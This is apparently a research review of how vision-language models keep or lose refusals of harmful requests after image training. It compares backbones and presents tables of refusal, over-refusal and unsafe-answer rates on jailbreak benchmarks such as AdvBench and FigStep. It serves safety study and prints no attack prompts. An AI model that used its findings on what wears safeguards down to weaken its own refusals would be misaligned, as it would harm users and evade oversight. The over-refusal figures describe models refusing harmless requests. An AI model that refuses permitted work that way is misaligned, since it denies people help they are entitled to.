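The newest Qwen-based models refuse most plainly harmful text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports refusal rates of 85.6%, 97.0% and 97.8% for Qwen3-VL at 2B, 8B and 32B. InternVL3.5, from a different developer but also built on Qwen3 language models, refused 92.3% at 8B and 90.9% at 14B. The two 8B models have fairly similar rates, though they may have started from different Qwen3 checkpoints. Rates this high also leave little room for differences between models to show. The harmless requests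 in the test are ordinary instructions that do not sound risky, so the models' low refusal rates on them, between 1.1% and 6.1%, are weak evidence of how much they over-refuse.

Taking a missing "before" rate from another study can produce a large but false drop in refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of text-only requests, while *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* reports that it refused only 39.1% of meme-based ones. Treating those rates as before and after would give a retention of 43% for an unchanged model. The memes probably account for only part of the difference, because the gap was smaller for a small InternVL2.5 model in the same meme study, which refused 62.6% of requests without a meme and 42.9% with one.

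### Measured pairs side by side

The table below lists the pairs with published text-only rates, including those from earlier sections. "Refusals" means answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. The other measures count answers that a judge considered safe or free of harmful content.

Rates are comparable only within a test. Vicuna 7B's retention ranges from 47% to 97% across tests and Llama-2-chat's from 51% to 86%, so the requests, judge and recipe together matter more than the difference between these two backbones. However, Llama-2-chat gave fairly similar results on mostly direct requests under two unrelated recipes. It kept 79% of its safe answers on SORRY-Bench in Lee and colleagues' conversion and 81% to 86% of its refusals of plain requests in MiniGPT-v2.

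| Backbone and finished model | Language weights trained | Test and measure | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 | All | AdvBench, refusals | 96.7% | 93.6% | 97% |
| | | AdvBench with push to agree, refusals | 30.6% | 21.7% | 71% |
| | | XSTest harmful questions, refusals | 90.5% | 73.5% | 81% |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B, LLaVA-1.5 | All | AdvBench, refusals | 99.6% | 97.9% | 98% |
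| | | AdvBench with push to agree, refusals | 50.2% | 25.8% | 51% |
| | | XSTest harmful questions, refusals | 94.5% | 90.0% | 95% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | Added matrices (LoRA) | AdvBench, refusals | 100% | 81.0% | 81% |
| | | AdvBench with push to agree, refusals | 92.5% | 77.5% | 84% |
| | | XSTest harmful questions, refusals | 97.0% | 83.5% | 86% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, LLaVA-1.5 recipe | All | SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak, safe answers | 89.6% | 45.6% | 51% |
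| Vicuna v1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 recipe | All | SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak, safe answers | 88.4% | 41.3% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, LLaVA-1.6 | All | Harmful captions, non-toxic answers | 33.8% | 33.0% | 98% |
| Phi-4-Mini, Phi-4-Multimodal | Added matrices only | Simulated harmful conversations, replies without harmful content | 96.3% | 96.0% | Over 99% |

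## Building on a base model that was never taught to refuse

Some developers start from a base model, which almost never refuses requests. Measuring how many refusals the finished model retains from its backbone is therefore not useful, since nearly all of its refusals must come from the data developers used in later training. These models give some idea of how much refusal behavior later training can supply on its own.

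### Base Llama 2 against Vicuna

Karamcheti and colleagues trained four vision-language models, using the Llama 2 base model and Vicuna v1.5 at 7B and 13B. All four used the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, the same image encoder and a single training stage. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks covering questions about pictures, locating objects, and harder tasks such as counting. They put the scores on a common scale and treated a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.01.

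The p-value for the difference between the two backbones was 0.35, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. On GQA, a test of spatial reasoning about pictures, the 7B model built on base Llama 2 scored 62.4% and the one built on Vicuna scored 62.6%. A second pair, Mistral 7B with and without instruction tuning, differed by less than one point on each of four question-answering benchmarks.

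The differences Karamcheti and colleagues did notice favored the base model. The models built on Vicuna gave longer answers and more often described things that weren't in the picture, such as a knife in a man's hand. The group chose base models for its final model family, Prism. A builder who cares about these benchmarks has good reason to do the same.

### What 40,000 text conversations added

Karamcheti and colleagues describe the roughly 40,000 ShareGPT conversations as the only source of safety data in the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data. Some of these conversations contain ChatGPT's refusals. To see what the conversations contributed, the group retrained both 7B models without them.

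Average benchmark performance rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.14). Karamcheti and colleagues then typed offensive prompts into the models. The model built on base Llama 2 and trained without the conversations gave an openly racist answer to a racist question, while the version trained with them had some safeguards. They concluded that the conversations matter for "at least a minimal set of safeguards", especially when the backbone is a base model.

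They call this informal check "cursory" and don't report refusal rates or how many prompts they tried. They mostly probed for racism, xenophobia and gender bias, so the result may not extend to requests about fraud or weapons. The check shows that a small amount of ordinary chat data can teach a model built on a base model to decline some requests, but not how many it will decline.

The word "especially" suggests that removing the conversations did less harm to the model built on Vicuna. If so, some of Vicuna's tendency to refuse survived training on data that contained no safety examples. But the group published no example from that model, so this is weak evidence for any claim that a vision-language model inherits refusals from its language backbone.

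Removing the conversations did change scores a lot on one benchmark, VizWiz. Some of its questions can't be answered from the picture, and a good model has to recognise them.

| Backbone (7B) | ShareGPT conversations | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | Included | 77.1% | 62.6% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Removed | 77.1% | 62.9% | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| Llama 2 base | Included | 77.1% | 62.4% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
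| Llama 2 base | Removed | 77.1% | 62.9% | 45.5% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other three question-answering benchmarks barely moved, while VizWiz fell by 9.5 points for Vicuna and 12.4 for base Llama 2. Drops this large are unlikely to be chance, since varying the training from one to three passes over the data changed the VizWiz score by only about 3 points.

Perhaps the conversations, in which ChatGPT often explains that it can't help, teach a model that declining is an acceptable answer. Without them, nearly every training example rewards giving an answer. This is a guess, because the scores don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the models may just have become worse at following instructions. Admitting that a photo is too blurry to read is also a different skill from refusing to help with a crime. Still, Vicuna had been trained on a much larger set of ShareGPT conversations,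 and that earlier training did little to prevent the drop.

### Relearning refusals during conversion

The training data for LLaVA-1.5, which starts from Vicuna, includes the same 40,000 ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna learned its refusals from ShareGPT, so this training probably re-teaches a little of what Vicuna already knew, possibly with some of the same conversations. Nobody has measured the effect on refusal rates. If this inference is right, LLaVA-1.5's retention figures include both refusals that survived the training and refusals that the model relearned during it. Training Vicuna on image data alone might then cause a larger loss.

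The conversations might also help explain why Llama-2-chat and Vicuna had such similar refusal rates after the same conversion, since both were trained on the same small number of ChatGPT's refusals. If training erased most of what each backbone had learned earlier, the remaining refusals would have come largely from this shared source, and a base model given the same training might have refused almost as often.

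The safety filter in that experiment could have removed some of the few examples that teach a model to refuse. Lee and colleagues dropped every example that Llama Guard 3 flagged. When a user asks for something toxic and ChatGPT declines, a filter that checks the question may flag the whole conversation, so the refusal is removed along with the request.

Much of this could be tested without new training. Karamcheti and colleagues released the weights of every model they trained, including the one that gave racist answers. Four of them cover two backbones, each trained with and without the conversations. Running the same harmful and harmless requests on all four would show how many refusals come from Vicuna and how many from the 40,000 conversations. The two backbones use different prompt formats, and only Vicuna's includes a system prompt, so an evaluator would need to test whether that affects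 refusals too. Nobody seems to have published such results.

### Where recent open models start

Recent open models are often built on base models, even for products that have to decline harmful requests. Developers now often do the instruction tuning and safety training after the model has learned to use images. According to *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), early models such as LLaVA-1.5 inherited their safety mainly from the language model, whereas the newer Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL add safety alignment after text and images have been combined.

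The developers' own reports are clearer about the starting point than about the safety training.

| Model | Language model it starts from | Image-text training of the language model | Training after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5, "pre-trained weights" | About 2.6 trillion tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3, base or chat not stated | About 2.1 trillion tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, text-only distillation, reinforcement learning |
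| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5 or InternLM3, base versions only | About 200 billion tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 (probably base) or GPT-OSS-20B | About 250 billion tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |

InternVL3 is the most clearly documented case. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *InternVL3* that they initialised the language part only from base models, not instruction-tuned ones. They then trained all the weights on text and image data together, with about one token of plain text for every three from the image data. They call this native multimodal pre-training. It could in principle start from random weights, but they used existing models to save computation.

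The next version, *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), started from Qwen3 models that the paper lists as "pre-trained models", which probably means base versions again. Its joint training used about 116 million samples, roughly 170 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's instruction stage.

One InternVL3.5 model starts from GPT-OSS-20B instead. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, it published only versions that had already been through safety training. The InternVL3.5 models built on GPT-OSS and Qwen3 followed the same general recipe, so comparing their refusals would give some evidence of whether a safety-trained backbone still helps after training on this scale, although their architectures also differ. There seems to be no published comparison.

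Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes initialising the model with "pre-trained weights" from Qwen2.5, which most likely means the base model. That would match Qwen-VL, which also started from a base checkpoint. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) refers only to "Qwen3 backbones", which could mean base or chat versions. If they were chat versions, their refusals would have had to persist through training on about 2 trillion tokens. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-chat gave about half as many safe answers after only a single pass over LLaVA-1.5's data.

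Molmo, which Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Molmo and PixMo*, is harder to classify. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists Qwen2-72B as the starting point of the largest version but doesn't specify whether that was the base or the chat model.

Google's Gemma models fit the picture of an adapter joined to a language backbone less well. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, 2025) covers both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists the same two kinds for Gemma 4. The pre-trained Gemma 4 models already accept images, so instruction tuning comes after the model has learned to use them. The 12B version has no separate image encoder for an adapter to connect. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), it feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model.

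### Where the safety training enters

None of these reports describes a step as explicit as Meta's safety training for Llama-2-chat. The Qwen2.5-VL report comes closest. The model's fine-tuning data has about 2 million entries, half of them text-only, and includes a subset of "security-related queries". These could be harmful requests paired with refusals or ordinary questions about computer security. The model then went through DPO on both plain text and image-text data to match human preferences.

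Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only. It then trained the language part on text alone by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the general rewards covered instruction following, helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. The Qwen3-VL report describes no training stage devoted to refusals.

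Distillation is one plausible source of the refusals. If the stronger model refuses harmful requests and the distillation data includes such requests, the smaller model will learn to refuse them too, much as Vicuna learned from ChatGPT. Alibaba may also have included refusals in the fine-tuning data without describing them.

Both Qwen reports mention filters that discard questions and answers likely to lead to harmful output. These filters make the source of the refusals harder to explain, because a strict filter would also discard harmful requests that had received a proper refusal.

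Google is more explicit about timing but gives few details. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes measures during training and evaluations afterwards to align the fine-tuned models with Google's safety policies. It reports minimal violations for text and image inputs, with few unjustified refusals. In separate red-teaming, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attack success rose 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the first Gemma generation with image support, reaching 33.7%. It then fell to 12.3% in Gemma 4, though the cause is unknown.

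### High refusal rates without a chat backbone

Many of these models refuse most of the harmful text requests, wherever that behavior comes from. The table gives text-only rates from Zhang and colleagues, who used them as the baseline for their blank-image experiment. The d' and c values are calculated from those rates with the signal-detection formulas. The harmless requests all sound risky, so they are a demanding test of over-refusal.

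| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.54 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B Instruct | 94.0% | 46.9% | 1.63 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 96.9% | 50.3% | 1.86 | −0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct | 97.1% | 40.6% | 2.13 | −0.83 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.4% | 31.5% | 2.17 | −0.60 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, reasoning on | 76.8% | 3.5% | 2.54 | 0.54 |
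| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% | 4.5% | 2.43 | 0.48 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, some harmful examples removed | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |

The Qwen3-VL Instruct models refused 90% to 97% of harmful requests. The LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint, whose Vicuna backbone had learned to refuse before it was trained on images, refused 62%. A builder therefore doesn't need a backbone with strong refusals to produce a model that refuses often.

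Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 are somewhat better evidence than Qwen3-VL that refusals can come from later training, because Alibaba doesn't specify whether Qwen3-VL started from base or chat models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from pre-trained weights and refused 90.7% of harmful written requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. InternVL3.5 8B, which probably also started from a base model, refused 95.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

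Neither case is conclusive. Recent base models were probably pretrained on a lot of chatbot output, including refusals, so they may refuse more than the Llama 2 base model did. Someone would have to test the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models on the same requests to rule this out.

The high rates also come with a lot of over-refusal. Qwen3-VL 8B refused half of the harmless requests. With their reasoning modes off, the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B refused 87.4% and 81.4%. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reported low over-refusal for Qwen3-VL, but it tested harmless requests that didn't sound risky.

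Gemma 3 refused far fewer harmful requests than Qwen3-VL 8B but was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. With its own sensitivity and Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal threshold, Gemma 3 would refuse about 98% of harmful requests and 39% of harmless ones, improving on Qwen3-VL 8B in both cases. Much of the gap between the two models therefore reflects how readily they refuse, which developers can adjust in later training.

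InternVL3.5 8B's refusal threshold can move a lot without any training. Turning on its reasoning mode, which leaves the weights unchanged, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points and refusals of harmless ones by 28. An evaluator who compared a backbone in one mode with a finished model in the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of image training.

For models that learn from text and images before any safety training, the most informative baseline is an earlier stage of the same model. Google's pre-trained and instruction-tuned Gemma releases allow this comparison. NEO, a family of models without a separate image encoder, allows a finer one. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* notes that NEO's developers released checkpoints after pre-training, after a middle stage and after supervised fine-tuning. Running the same harmful and harmless requests on all three would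 show when refusals first appear.

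## Why vision-language training wears refusals down

A backbone that has learned to refuse usually refuses less after vision-language training, even though most of the training data are ordinary questions about ordinary pictures. The cause could be harmful examples hidden in the data, how much training changes the weights, which layers it changes, or a habit of answering that the model learns from the data. Researchers have tested each possibility on vision-language models, mainly LLaVA-1.5 and its close relatives. But explanations of why a stricter backbone provides so little extra protection come almost entirely from studies of text-only models fine-tuned on text.

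### Harmful examples in the data

When Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, it flagged 247 of about 665,000 examples as harmful. These included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. The true number is probably higher, because Llama Guard misses some harmful text.

Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The table shows failures, meaning answers without a refusal phrase, on XSTest's harmful questions and on AdvBench requests that tell the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. They used LoRA, a lighter training method described below, for half of the retrained models.

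| Model | XSTest, 7B | AdvBench with push to agree, 7B | XSTest, 13B | AdvBench with push to agree, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 backbone | 9.5% | 69.4% | 5.5% | 49.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, original data | 26.5% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 74.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 22.5% | 73.3% | 6.5% | 63.5% |
| LoRA, original data | 31.0% | 82.3% | 14.5% | 82.7% |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 21.5% | 76.0% | 10.5% | 63.3% |

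With full fine-tuning, cleaning undid about a quarter to three quarters of the increase in failures, depending on the test and the model's size. The XSTest differences could be chance, since 4 points is only eight questions. The 11-point drop for the 13B model on AdvBench is more reliable. It suggests that a few hundred harmful examples can noticeably increase failures, but even after cleaning, that model failed 14 points more often than its backbone.

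Some of the improvement came from the model becoming more cautious overall. The cleaned 7B model also refused 16.9% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 8.8% for the original LLaVA-1.5.

Lee and colleagues filtered the pictures as well as the text, and Llama-2-chat still lost about half of its safe answers. Their filter may also have removed some examples of refusal. This doesn't seem to have been the main effect of filtering for Zong and colleagues, whose models refused more often when trained on cleaned data. A better filter would keep flagged questions whose answers are refusals.

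Experiments on text-only models also show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces the loss of refusals to a small subset of harmless-looking data and names direct responses as one possible source. Guo and colleagues tested how much careful selection helps by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. The model trained on them still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second selection method lowered the rate only to 66.7%.

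### How much the weights change

If refusals fade because training moves the weights, a method that moves them less should preserve more refusals. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is such a method. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W, whereas LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

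On the original data, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA produced more failures than full fine-tuning at both model sizes and on all three harmful test sets, including AdvBench without the added instruction. On the cleaned data, the two methods gave broadly similar results. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples and so picked up more from the 247 harmful ones.

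This explanation fits their results, but nobody has tested it directly. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, showed that a model can easily pick up harmful behaviour through LoRA. They trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about faces, then asked it unrelated questions about pictures. A separate language model scored Gemma's worst answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average was 39.1 at rank 8 and 71.4 at rank 256, so LoRA with fewer trainable parameters did less damage. Their experiment used deliberately harmful data on a model that could already process images, so it provides little evidence about ordinary vision-language training.

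In text-only models, LoRA often protects refusals. When Guo and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the model gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of requests, fewer than before training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

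The amount of training data may explain why LLaVA-1.5 was different. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' LoRA model gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of requests, compared with 71.2% after full fine-tuning. LLaVA-1.5's instruction set is about 130 times larger, so any protection from LoRA could have disappeared long before training ended.

Which weights change also matters more than the size of the change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier work in which altering a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

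### Which layers change

Earlier research on text-only models found that a group of middle layers is important for recognising and declining harmful requests. In Llama-2-chat 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, these were layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues tested whether vision-language training disturbs these layers.

Every 400 training steps, they gave harmful questions to the original Llama-2-chat and to the model they were converting. At each layer, they compared the two models' hidden states at the last position using cosine similarity. The similarity stayed close to 1 in the earliest layers, fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and reached about 0.2 in the deepest layers. The middle layers drifted early in training.

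Text-only models show a similar early drift. A model's refusal direction is the average difference between its internal states for harmful and harmless requests. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked this direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it shifted in all of them, most strongly near the start.

Drift in hidden states alone can't show which layers caused the drop in refusals. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a change in layer 3 also alters the hidden states in layer 10. Two models that give different answers will have different states in their late layers, whatever the cause.

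Freezing layers is a better test. Lee and colleagues repeated the conversion with different groups of layers frozen and the rest trained as usual.

| Backbone and frozen layers | Unsafe answers, text only | Unsafe answers, with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, none | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-chat, 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
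| Llama-2-chat, 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-2-chat, 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |
| Vicuna v1.5, none | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 6 to 14 | 47.6% | 93.7% | 29.6% | 60.0% |

Unsafe answers fell only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Freezing layers 15 to 31 protected almost twice as many layers, including those that had drifted furthest, but it didn't reduce unsafe answers and badly hurt image understanding. This is good evidence that the location of the changes matters more than their total size.

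The middle layers explain only part of the loss. Freezing them undid about a third of Llama-2-chat's loss on text and about a quarter of Vicuna's. If the starting point were the 54.4% from Lee and colleagues' main results, Llama-2-chat's gain would fall from 17 points to 13, close to Vicuna's 11, so the strictly trained backbone may not have gained more after all. Lee and colleagues also used the layer range found for Llama-2-chat on Vicuna, and a different range might suit Vicuna better.

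### A habit of answering

Nearly every example in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data trains the model to answer. The resulting model might still recognise a harmful request but have learned to always comply. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* calls this a compliance bias and tests this explanation by teaching models to refuse harmless questions.

The researchers took 2,000 conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples and trained the finished LLaVA-1.5 7B on the combined set. None of the added material explained what makes a request harmful, but the failure rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6% on *MM-SafetyBench*'s image-based attacks and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep.

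About 29% of the new training examples were refusals. The trained model refused nearly all the attacks and almost none of the ordinary LLaVA requests, though it refused about 12% of requests from another image dataset. If it had merely learned to refuse about 29% of the time, it would still have failed on about 70% of the attacks and refused many ordinary requests. The model must still have been able to tell most harmful requests from harmless ones.

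The effect on written requests was much smaller. Refusals of XSTest's harmful questions rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%. The researchers then added similar refusals to the full LLaVA-1.5 instruction data and repeated the second training stage from Vicuna 7B:

| Refusals added to the training data | Failures on *MM-SafetyBench* | Failures on FigStep | XSTest harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
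| None | 96.4% | 100% | 75.5% |
| 2% | 58.9% | 99.4% | 77.0% |
| 5% | 60.1% | 99.8% | 73.0% |

The added refusals prevented many failures on *MM-SafetyBench*, but the XSTest results differed by only three questions in one direction and five in the other. This is good evidence that the habit of answering causes failures with images, but weak evidence that it causes the loss of text refusals. However, all the added refusals came from conversations about images, so the model may have learned to refuse only when there is a picture. Adding refusals of text-only requests would be a fairer test for text.

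Training on very short answers can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small text-only chat models on several tasks, including multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

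Much of LLaVA-1.5's data also calls for one-word answers, and Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, so the same error could have inflated their figures. That error can't explain the whole loss, because their converted Llama-2-chat wrote malicious code that the original had refused to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm rates often rose early in training and then fell. Their two 8B models ended with about the same harm rates they started with, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe.

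### Why a stricter backbone gains so little

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the main explanations for fragile safety training in text-only models. Safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small set of weights. Models may tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. The new training data may also resemble the data used for safety training. Any of these could leave a strict backbone nearly as exposed as a lenient one.

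Guo and colleagues tested the effect of strictness directly. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as released, and made two stricter versions of each, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar collection. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

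| Model and extra safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The models with 256 extra examples started out safer than the released versions but ended up less safe in all four comparisons. Those with 10,000 extra examples did better than the released versions in three of the four, though only one gain was large.

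This fine-tuning was harsher than LLaVA-1.5's. Guo and colleagues made five passes over the examples at a higher learning rate, and the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Llama-2-chat's general abilities didn't decline when Lee and colleagues converted it into a vision-language model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that strictness offers little protection than it is a guide to how far refusals should fall in a vision-language model.

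Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found somewhat more protection. They taught Llama 2 base models to follow instructions, gave them different numbers of safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on about 52,000 Alpaca examples. They chose the 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples at random. The figures are again shares of unsafe answers.

| Safety examples | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
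|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 71.0% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 28.7% | 59.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 11.3% | 53.3% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 9.0% | 38.0% |

Models with the most safety data remained the safest after fine-tuning, but their lead over models with none shrank from 60 points to 23 at 7B and from 62 to 12 at 13B. A thousand safety examples made a large difference before fine-tuning, but that difference did not last.

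Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied how the similarity between safety examples and later fine-tuning data affects a model's safety. They measured each example's similarity to that data in a model's internal representations, then trained some models on the most similar safety examples and others on the least similar. Models trained on dissimilar examples lost less of their safety during fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples and Alpaca fine-tuning, the 7B models gave unsafe answers to 39.7% of requests when the safety examples were dissimilar and 44.7% when they were similar. The largest gap they report is 10.3 points.

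They leave image-text data to future work, and their explanation doesn't easily fit vision-language training. By their account, Llama-2-chat's refusals should have been fairly durable, because questions about photographs look very different from the harmful written requests in its safety training. Vicuna's should have been more vulnerable, because LLaVA-1.5's data include ShareGPT conversations like those that taught Vicuna to refuse. But Lee and colleagues found almost equal losses of refusals in the two models. Data that look different to a person may still be similar in a model's internal representations, and nobody seems to have measured this similarity for the two backbones.

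Another explanation predicts that strict backbones will lose refusals faster. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. The more deeply a model is aligned, the further and faster it reverts. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the effect is also stronger in larger models.

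Guo and colleagues' results with 256 safety examples fit this prediction, but most of their results with 10,000 do not. The evidence for elasticity also comes from training that deliberately reverses alignment, unlike training on ordinary questions about pictures. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the larger LLaVA-1.5 kept more of its refusals of plain requests than the smaller one, the opposite of what elasticity predicts.

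Guo and colleagues propose instead that a model still detects harm but stops acting on it. They translated the hidden state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the safety-trained Llama model, refusal words overtook compliance words near the final layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger.

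They also copied hidden states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but this is less informative than it looks because that state determines the next word almost directly. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers were overriding a signal to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes a similar split in audio models, which still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it.

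This account would explain why strictness helps so little. Extra safety training may strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, but leave it where ordinary training can easily disrupt it. Llama-2-chat's results on written requests are compatible with this, since most of the measured change was in its refusal threshold. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiment is harder to explain, because freezing layers 15 to 31 should have helped if the late layers were the main problem. Perhaps training shifted the earlier layers towards answering instead, once the later ones could no longer change.

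The timing of safety training may matter more than its amount. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only base model on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 90% of them maths problems and 10% harmful. The model then gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time. When they instead mixed 1,000 safety examples into the fine-tuning, the rate was 2.0%.

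## Adding safety training, and whether the backbone still matters

Builders can teach a model to refuse, rather than rely on the backbone for refusals, by adding safety examples during or after vision-language training. Many studies take these examples from VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs based on 2,000 images, which Zong and colleagues built with GPT-4. Nearly half of the images are harmful, such as hateful memes, and each of these comes with one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with an ordinary question that is answered and an unsafe request that is refused. About two thirds of the examples are therefore refusals, and every example includes an image.

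A builder has four main options:

1. Mix safety examples into the instruction data and train on everything together.
2. Convert the backbone first, then fine-tune the finished model on safety examples.
3. Convert the backbone first, then use DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers.
4. Train one copy of the finished model for safety and another for ability, then average their weights.

Lee and colleagues tried all four on models they had converted with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Before any safety training, these models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the text-only requests and nearly all of the requests with images.

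| Safety training | Backbone (7B) | Unsafe answers, text only | Unsafe answers, with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard mixed in | Llama-2-chat | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| | Vicuna v1.5 | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| VLGuard afterwards | Llama-2-chat | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| | Vicuna v1.5 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
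| Text-only preference pairs | Tulu 2 | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
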